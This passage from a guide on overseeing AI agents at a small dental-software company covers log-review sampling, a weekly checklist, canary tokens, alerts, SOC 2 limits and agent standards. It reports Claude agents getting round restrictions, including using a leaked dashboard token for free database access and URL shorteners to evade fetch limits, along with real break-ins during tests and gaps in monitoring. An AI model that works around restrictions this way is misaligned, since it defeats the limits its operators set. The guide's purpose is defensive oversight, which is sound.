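Reading a random sample of sessions seems like a sensible way to save time. Suppose a reviewer reads a share *f* of all sessions and recognizes a bad one with probability *r*. The chance of catching any particular bad session is *fr*, so the chance of missing it is 1 − *fr*. If there are *k* bad sessions, the chance of catching at least one is

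1 − (1 − *fr*)ᵏ

If the reviewer reads 10% of sessions and recognizes 70% of the bad ones they read, the chance of catching at least one of three bad sessions is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. If Copperbeck's agents run 200 sessions a week and each takes ten minutes to read, this review would take more than three hours a week.

It is much better to review every session that contains a high-risk event. For Copperbeck, these events are deletions of live data, new credentials or permissions, messages or forms sent to anyone outside its usual contacts, and refused actions that the agent retried another way. A script can find these sessions in the action log, and the reviewer can usually check the event without reading the whole session. The same formula applies, but *f* is now the share of bad sessions that contain a high-risk event.

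| What the reviewer reads | Chance of catching at least one of three bad sessions |
|---|---|
| One session out of 200 | 1% |
| A random 10% | 20% |
| All high-risk events, if half of bad sessions contain one | 73% |
| All high-risk events, if 80% of bad sessions contain one | 91% |
| All high-risk events, if every bad session contains one | 97% |

The result therefore depends on choosing the right events. The false police tip would be on Copperbeck's list because the model sent a form to an outsider, but a list of only deletions and payments would have left it out.

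The 97% is also optimistic, because the formula assumes that the reviewer's chance of recognizing each bad session is independent of the others. Three sessions that go wrong in the same way will often look equally harmless to the same person. In the extreme case, the reviewer recognizes either all three or none, and the chance of catching at least one falls from 97% to 70%. For the random sample, it falls only from 20% to 19%, because the reviewer misses most bad sessions by never opening them. Once a team reads all its high-risk events, it gains more from having different people take turns reviewing than from reading more sessions.

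The 70% recognition rate is an assumption, and good measurements of how well people spot bad agent sessions are hard to find. Copperbeck can estimate its own rate by having a colleague stage a bad session in the test account every month or so without telling the reviewer. The estimate will be rough, since a reviewer who catches seven out of ten staged sessions could have a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, but the team can learn from each miss.

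### A 30-minute weekly review

Copperbeck schedules its log review for the same time every Tuesday. Before each review, a script compares the week's accounts, permissions and domains with all those previously recorded and lists the new ones. Without the script, the reviewer would spend most of the half hour downloading and sorting records.

| Check | Minutes | What counts as a finding | Owner | Action |
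|---|---|---|---|---|
| New credentials and permissions | 6 | A credential that isn't on the company's list or never expires; a permission that no current task needs | GitHub organization owner or AWS administrator | Revoke it that day unless somebody can name the task that needs it |
| Production access | 6 | A coding, build or support agent's login in the live AWS account; more patient records opened than the week's tickets explain | AWS administrator | Revoke the access, list the affected records and tell the clinics if any data went to the wrong person |
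| Denied actions | 5 | The same refusal several times; a refusal followed by success through another route | Developer who runs the agent | Close the other route, or grant the one permission the task needs |
| New network destinations | 4 | A domain that no task explains | Developer who runs the agent | Block it and read the session that contacted it |
| Unusual spending | 2 | A service that costs over twice its average for the past four weeks | Administrator of the model or cloud account | Find the session responsible and lower the limit |
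| One full transcript | 7 | An action missing from the log; a secret in the text; damage missing from the agent's summary | That week's reviewer | Correct the log script, revoke the secret or add a new high-risk event |

The review will take longer than half an hour in a week with several findings. The reviewer's job is to assign each finding to its owner, not to fix everything during the review.

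The checks for denied actions and new destinations cover the behavior behind most of the cases in Anthropic's October report. The company calls it "persistence", meaning that when a restriction keeps Claude from completing a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 was working on a researcher's statistics project. The state agency that held the data charged for access, but its public dashboard exposed a token, and the model used that token to search the database for free. Anthropic says that in other cases Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. At Copperbeck, a shortener's domain would appear on the list of new destinations the first time an agent used it.

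Reading one transcript out of 200 is very unlikely to catch a bad session (1% in the earlier table). Copperbeck does it to check the log and to learn what normal work looks like. The reviewer picks a session at random and compares the agent's actions in the transcript with the log entries. If the agent published a file that the log doesn't record, the log may have missed other publications too.

The five employees take turns, so each does a review every five weeks, and nobody checks the sessions of their own agent. Ruth believes she knows what her agent did, so she may approve of a shortcut that a colleague would question. At the end of each review, the reviewer briefly records the date, the findings, their owners and the deadlines. The next reviewer starts with any findings that are still open. If someone skips a weekly review, events from the two weeks between reviews wait seven days on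 average instead of 3.5, so the company should name a substitute whenever the reviewer is away.

### Having a model read the sessions

No employee has time to read all 200 sessions, but a language model can. Anthropic's experience suggests that choosing what the model reads matters as much as how well it reads. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

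Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The AI agent it used to search for relevant transcripts missed some, including the fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic found that case only in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then read those. The scan found the four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity.

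This is encouraging, but finding four known cases is a small test, and nobody knows how many others, if any, the scan missed. Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of the overreaching actions in Anthropic's test, but a model that reads whole transcripts could do better or worse.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a small team. Suppose two of the week's 200 sessions are bad, and the model flags 83% of bad sessions and 5% of good ones. It will flag about 10 good sessions and fewer than two bad ones, so only about one flag in seven will be correct. If an employee needs three minutes to check each flag, checking them all will take longer than the whole weekly review. Copperbeck can reduce the work by having the model quote the exact command that prompted each flag and rank the flags by possible damage, so that the reviewer checks only the top five.

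Copperbeck should add the model to its review and keep all six checks. A script should first compare the session identifiers in the action log with the transcripts to confirm that the model has received every session. The reviewing model should have no tools or credentials, because the transcripts contain text from strangers. The company also needs to remove secrets before sending anything, and leave out the support agent's transcripts unless its contracts allow sharing patients' data with the model's provider.

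### Alerts that should not wait

A few events can do too much damage in a week to wait for the next review. Copperbeck sends an immediate alert to two employees' phones in these cases:

- Someone uses a canary token, which is a fake secret or file that raises an alert when anyone uses it.
- Someone tries to delete the live database or a backup, or turns off deletion protection.
- An account gains administrator rights, or a new long-lived credential appears in the live AWS account.
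- A secret scanner finds a key in a public repository.
- The agents' test account starts more servers than usual, or spending on the language model passes its daily limit.
- The nightly backup or log copy doesn't arrive. A separate program has to check for this, because a backup job that has crashed can't report its own failure.

Each alert should include the first step, such as which credential to revoke and where. Copperbeck should keep the list of alerts short, because too many will probably cause the same fatigue as too many permission prompts. If a rule produces more than about one false alarm a week, the company should narrow it or move the check to the weekly review.

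An alert can speed up the response but can't stop the action. An alert that comes at a random time has about a three in four chance of falling outside a 40-hour working week, and Copperbeck has nobody on duty at night. Where possible, the system should block the action first and alert someone afterward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that does this during the company's tests. When the program detects a model trying to escape its test environment, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Copperbeck can do something similar by setting up a database to refuse deletions and alerting someone to each refusal.

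### How to place a canary token

The most useful canary for Copperbeck is a fake AWS key, because both thieves and overreaching agents look for credentials. An employee can set one up in about half an hour:

1. **Create the key.** Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst, generates AWS keys that look real but give access to nothing, and sends an email when someone tries one. Copperbeck can also create an AWS user with no permissions and set up its own alert for any request from that user.
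2. **Put it where a search would find it.** On each laptop, the key goes in the coding agent's AWS credentials file, next to the login for the test account, under a name such as `prod-admin`. It must not be the default login, or ordinary commands would set off the alert.
3. **Use a different key in each place.** The alert then identifies the laptop or build job that the key came from. Copperbeck adds every canary to its list of credentials, so that a colleague doesn't mistake one for a real leak.
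4. **Exclude it from secret scans.** Some scanners test whether a key works, which would trigger the alert.
5. **Test it.** The employee uses the key once, checks that both phones receive the alert and notes how long it took.

If a canary goes off, Copperbeck should assume that someone has read everything stored beside it. It should first stop the agent on that machine and revoke the real credentials there. An employee should then read the latest transcripts to find out whether the agent tried the key itself or a thief had copied it.

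A canary key can miss a theft because it triggers an alert only when someone uses it. A thief who takes only the source code will never set it off. The alert may also fail if the network allowlist blocks AWS, because the request never arrives, but the proxy's log will still contain the refused connection.

Copperbeck can place a second kind of canary in its live database, an invented clinic with one invented patient whose email address nobody has ever used. No real ticket concerns that clinic, so the support agent's lookup tool can send an alert whenever someone requests the record. If a message arrives at the patient's address, someone has probably copied the database, a theft the company might otherwise never notice. The booking software must leave this clinic out of its reminders so that Copperbeck's own messages don't cause a false alarm.

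## Where a minimal setup falls short of enterprise-grade assurance

Large customers often want enterprise-grade assurance, which is independently tested evidence that a company's controls are well designed and worked throughout a stated period. Suppose a chain of 40 dental clinics wants to buy Copperbeck's software and asks for proof that the company controls its agents. Copperbeck can show its token settings, action log and weekly review notes, but the five employees who run the controls also produced all of this evidence. Copperbeck's controls could still be good, and an agent could delete the wrong database even at a company that has independently tested evidence.

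### What a SOC 2 report tests

US software companies usually provide assurance through a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. The criteria come from the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, and cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. KPMG, which performs these examinations, says in its guide *SOC2* (2025) that the company's own management chooses which categories, services and period the report covers.

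A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a single date. For example, the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers its software platform as of 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. According to arc42's *SOC 2*, that period is at least three months and typically six to twelve. The Type 2 report for minware (2025), which makes software that analyzes development work, covers only the security category for the year to 30 September 2025.

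Copperbeck has a rule that a colleague must review every change to its main code. For a Type 1 report, an auditor would check that GitHub is set to enforce the rule. For Type 2, the auditor would also pick changes from across the period and look for evidence that someone reviewed each one. Suppose 2% of the year's changes skipped review and the auditor checks 25 at random. The chance of finding at least one is

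1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%

so the auditor would more likely than not see a perfect record. For this reason, auditors offer "reasonable assurance", not certainty. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report Example* (2026) warns that controls can fail through human error or deliberate circumvention, and that the conclusions apply only to the period tested.

The evidence also goes out of date. KPMG says firms usually aim to issue a report 30 to 45 days after the period ends. If a company gets one report a year, a customer who reads the latest one just before the next appears is relying on tests that ended about 13 months earlier.

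### What the report leaves out about agents

The AICPA last revised the SOC 2 criteria in 2022, before coding agents were in wide use. The criteria are general enough to cover an agent's login or logs, but the auditor examines these only if management includes the agent in the system being audited. The clinic chain should therefore check whether the report's system description mentions agents.

A SOC 2 examination doesn't normally test how an agent behaves, such as whether it follows instructions hidden in a ticket. An auditor tests whether the company followed its own controls, and a company can follow a control and still lose its data. At DataTalks.Club, the owner let the agent run the command that destroyed the database. An auditor checking only that a person approved each destructive command could have concluded that the control was followed.

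An agent's behavior can also change while its controls stay the same. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to outages and security incidents. It could read the company's logs, post in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterward, the agent found the cause before anyone arrived, then asked a second agent, which could write code, to prepare a fix. Nobody had planned for the two agents to work together. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so the important control worked, but an audit that ended in October would not have shown the new behavior.

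### Standards made for agents

Companies can get certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Clinton says adding it is often a small step for a company that already has ISO 27001, the equivalent for information security. The certificate covers how a company assigns responsibility and handles risk, so it doesn't show that a particular agent is safe. AIUC-1, a private standard launched in 2025, is closer to what the clinic chain wants because it combines an audit with technical tests of the agent.

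Most of the other work is unfinished. Ganesan lists several drafts on how agents should identify themselves to services, along with working groups at the FIDO Alliance (the body behind passkeys) and a project at NIST, the US standards agency. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) names ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, traceable identity and human oversight. It finds that some already have usable tools, but that the safety of several agents working together is still a research problem.

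Security testing for agents is also immature. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that small changes in wording can alter test results, and that the tests only partly reflect real use. A certificate based on such tests is better than none, but the clinic chain should ask what the testers tried and which version of the model they used.

### Seven differences between the setups

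The table compares Copperbeck's setup with what a well-run large company typically has.

| | Large company | Copperbeck | What can still go wrong | Cheapest partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking before an action | A checkpoint compares each request with the agent's task | Limits at GitHub, AWS and the database; spending caps | An action that every service allows but nobody asked for | Tie risky tools to the task, such as refunds only on refund tickets |
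| Round-the-clock detection | Security staff work in shifts | Alerts to two phones; a weekly review | Damage at night that continues until morning | Run unattended agents only in working hours; let an alert cut off the agent |
| Separation of duties | Different people make, approve and audit changes | A colleague reviews code | One administrator changes a rule, then does what it prohibited | Divide the administrator accounts among the staff |
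| Logs that administrators cannot alter | Live copies go to a system that another team runs | Locked copies, made nightly | Someone edits the log before the copy, or turns logging off | Send high-risk events to locked storage immediately |
| Attribution to a person | Each login is tied to one person's task | An account for each agent, matched to an employee | Nobody clearly started a shared agent's task | Let only employees start the build agent, and log who did |
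| Full inventory of agents | A registry; services refuse agents that aren't on it | Lists of credentials, MCP servers and skills | An employee connects a new agent and tells nobody | Compare the list each month with the apps authorized in each service |
| Independent testing | Outside auditors and attackers | Bad sessions that colleagues stage | All five employees overlook the same weakness | Trade tests with another small company |

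OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example of an action that every service allows but nobody asked for. An agent that pays invoices tries to renew a subscription to document-signing software that is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. Copperbeck's support agent could similarly refund $40 to a clinic that had only asked about opening hours. The refund tool should therefore work only if the ticket is a refund request, and ordinary code or an employee, not the agent, should decide whether it is one.

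Copperbeck can't provide round-the-clock detection with its own staff. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before vacations, which is nearly the whole company. It can instead have a script cut off an agent when an alert arrives. OpenAI points out that this takes two steps, because stopping an agent may leave its tokens working, and revoking a token doesn't stop work already underway. The script needs permission to do both, and the agent must not be able to access the script.

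Large companies are often slow too. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organizations took an average of 67 days to contain incidents caused by insiders. That figure is for human insiders, not agents, but it suggests that having security staff doesn't guarantee a quick response.

Five people are enough to separate duties. Two can administer the live AWS account and two others the backup account. The fifth can own the GitHub organization, with one of the backup administrators as a substitute. Someone who steals one person's login then can't destroy both the live data and the backups, even if a misconfigured retention lock leaves the backups unprotected.

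Copperbeck's logging is the closest of its controls to a large company's, apart from the gap before each nightly copy. The tools that issue refunds and look up patients can close part of that gap by writing each log entry directly to the locked storage.

OpenAI recommends that the inventory record each agent's owner, its purpose, the systems and data it can reach and the actions it can take. Copperbeck has seven known agents, so its inventory fits on one page. Agents that someone connected to a work account without reporting them are harder to find. GitHub, the email provider and the ticket system can each list the apps that have access, and the company's card statement may show a subscription nobody mentioned.

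For a simple outside test, a developer from another company can spend an afternoon sending malicious tickets to a copy of Copperbeck's support agent in the test account, and Copperbeck can do the same for that company. This brings in someone who doesn't share the staff's assumptions, though it isn't a certification. Preparing for outsiders can also help, as it did when Anthropic found the break-in that its own scan had missed.

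### What official and company guidance asks for

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner cybersecurity agencies in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on AI agents. They wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. Their main advice is that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad access. They also suggest considering simpler solutions, including dropping a repetitive process that has little value.

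This advice doesn't suit Copperbeck's support agent, because the agent reads patients' records. Better logs and narrower tokens reduce the risk, but they don't make the records less sensitive. The advice would suit a version that answers only from the help articles. It suits the coding agents better, since they work only with made-up patient data and a colleague reviews their code.

OpenAI's guide is written for security chiefs at large companies. Its most useful idea for a small team is the "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome an agent can produce before somebody else has to make a decision. Copperbeck can state this in one sentence for each agent. For the support agent, the maximum is $200 in refunds a day, plus whatever the agent can do to the records and bookings of the clinic that sent the ticket. If nobody can write that sentence for an agent, the team doesn't yet know what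 it has allowed the agent to do.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) asks for the least. Its lowest implementation group contains 56 of the 153 safeguards in the CIS Controls. Those 56 include inventories of software and accounts and an isolated backup, but no penetration tests, in which hired attackers look for weaknesses. CIS published a guide on agents in April and, in July, a spreadsheet for tracking who is responsible for each safeguard across models, agents and MCP servers (CIS, 2026). Copperbeck could use the spreadsheet instead of designing its own.

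The next table lists some of the main requests in the Five Eyes and OpenAI guides, with a judgment on whether five people could meet them. The first and third are among the things the Five Eyes agencies want in place before an organization starts using agents.

| Request | Source | Could five people do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents minimal access, with credentials that expire when the job ends | Australian Signals Directorate, OpenAI | Yes, where the service offers such credentials |
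| Keep a current list of agents | Australian Signals Directorate, OpenAI | Yes |
| Write an incident plan and practice it | Australian Signals Directorate, OpenAI | Yes, twice a year |
| Start with little access and widen it gradually | Australian Signals Directorate | Yes |
| Write a threat model, which sets out how each agent could go wrong and what would limit the harm | Australian Signals Directorate, OpenAI | A short version, one page per agent |
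| Get regular outside reviews | Australian Signals Directorate | Partly, by trading tests |
| Check every request at a central point | Australian Signals Directorate | Not without a platform |
| Require fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged request | Australian Signals Directorate | No |

OpenAI suggests two scenarios for the practice sessions: a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data. Copperbeck could spend half an hour on each. In the first, an employee announces that the MCP server for tickets is malicious, and the others have to disable it, revoke its key and find out what it read.

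### What an orchestration platform adds

Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe an open-source orchestration platform made by their company. When a user sends a message, Agyn starts the agent in its own set of containers and issues it a new digital certificate. The platform deletes the certificate when the agent stops, which by default is after five minutes without activity. The agent can contact only services that the company's rules permit.

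Each MCP server runs in a separate container with its own files, and the platform normally gives a secret only to the MCP server that needs it. A malicious server therefore can't read another server's key. The company defines its agents in text files, so a colleague can review a change to an agent's permissions the same way as a code change.

Agyn would give Copperbeck stronger attribution and a better inventory, because every agent on the platform has a definition and an identity. But it needs Kubernetes, a system for running containers across servers, and several other programs. Installation takes one command, but keeping all of this updated and secure could take more time than Copperbeck now spends on its agents. The platform also wouldn't include agents that employees run elsewhere.

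Benkovich and Valkov list hard spending caps, which Copperbeck already has, among the features Agyn still lacks. They compare Agyn's features with those of four rivals but report no attacks on it. They claim that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials, but such a model could still misuse any service it is allowed to use, as happened in the GitHub MCP leak.

Not every platform isolates secrets. According to Benkovich and Valkov, who have an interest in the comparison, the open-source platform kagent puts the language model key in an environment variable, and Google's open-source AX has no credential isolation. A team should check where a platform stores keys before assuming they are safer there than on a laptop.

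### The Agent Authenticator

The Agent Authenticator goes further than a platform by changing how an agent proves its identity. Ganesan bases the design on passkeys, which let people log in with a key that never leaves their phone or computer. For Ruth's agent, it would work like this:

1. Ruth uses her own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services the agent may contact, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date.
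2. The agent asks to upload code. The harness adds the address of the service, which it takes from the live connection, so a misled model can't substitute another address.
3. A separate program, the authenticator, compares the request with the mandate. If the mandate allows it, the authenticator signs the request with a key in the laptop's security chip. It has a different key for each service.
4. If the action needs approval, Ruth's phone shows her exactly what the agent wants to do. Her approval covers that one action, and nobody can reuse it.
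5. GitHub checks the signature, the mandate and any approval, then issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key.

A thief who copied the token from the laptop couldn't use it on another machine. If Ruth's agent passed work to a second agent, the second could receive only the same permissions or fewer. At PocketOS, with a mandate that covered only web domains, the authenticator should have refused to let the agent delete a volume, provided the agent had no other way to log in.

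Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents in the paper and contained the other two, but nobody has built a full implementation to test these judgments. An attacker with administrator rights on a laptop could still get a signature, because most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested it. Services would also have to accept the new signatures, and people might approve requests on their phones as carelessly as they do on their laptops.

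### Large companies' controls also fail

A security department, a platform and outside reviewers don't guarantee that a company has its agents under control. Anthropic has all of these, as well as detailed knowledge of its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes sandboxes, reviews of code changes, automated monitoring of transcripts, and classifiers (programs that recognize dangerous activity) that block actions. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

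Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

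Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though the researchers state that it removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. A SOC 2 auditor also depends on the company it audits for access, but works to established criteria. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators of AI companies lack such criteria, because the companies don't make standardized claims about risk and there are no settled methods for testing those claims.

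METR asked whether advanced models might cause a catastrophe, which is a very different question from whether Ruth's agent will delete a branch. The review therefore doesn't show that large companies' ordinary controls are useless. It does show that even companies with large security budgets can't get some kinds of evidence, because nobody yet knows how to produce it.

Ordinary gaps can also last a long time at large companies. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. In July 2026, Clinton acknowledged that Anthropic's formal audit logs did not include activity in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, so customers had to collect those records through a separate export.

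### When a team has outgrown the minimal setup

The first sign is regulated data, which Copperbeck already has. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires companies that handle patient records for clinics to log and examine activity in the systems that hold those records. A weekly review may help meet that duty, but a lawyer should decide whether it is enough. Until then, it is safest to keep the support agent away from patient records.

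A customer's contract may also require proof that controls work. If the clinic chain insists on a Type 2 report, Copperbeck needs at least three months of working controls and another 30 to 45 days for the report, or at least four months plus preparation. If the chain wants a full year of evidence, the wait is more than 13 months. KPMG suggests considering a Type 1 report first, which Copperbeck could offer in the meantime. Copperbeck should start keeping dated evidence of its reviews and restore tests well before a customer asks, because it can't honestly create those records afterward.

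Growth can make manual review impractical. Suppose the agents' 200 weekly sessions produce ten high-risk events, and each takes two minutes to check, for a total of 20 minutes. If Copperbeck signs up enough clinics to produce 2,000 sessions a week, the same checks will take more than three hours, and employees will start skipping them. An agent that acts for hundreds of clinics can also repeat one mistake across all of them before anyone looks. At that scale, a platform that checks each request automatically may cost less than the staff time it replaces.

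The law may also require logs. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers (organizations that use an AI system in their work) to assign competent people to oversee any system the Act classes as high-risk, and to keep that system's automatic logs for at least six months. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for most high-risk uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a team with European customers should confirm the date now in force.

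The Act lists triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use, but not booking appointments or answering support tickets. If Copperbeck let its agent decide which patients in pain get an urgent appointment, the agent might count as high-risk. Copperbeck would then probably have to keep the agent's transcripts longer than its usual 90 days.
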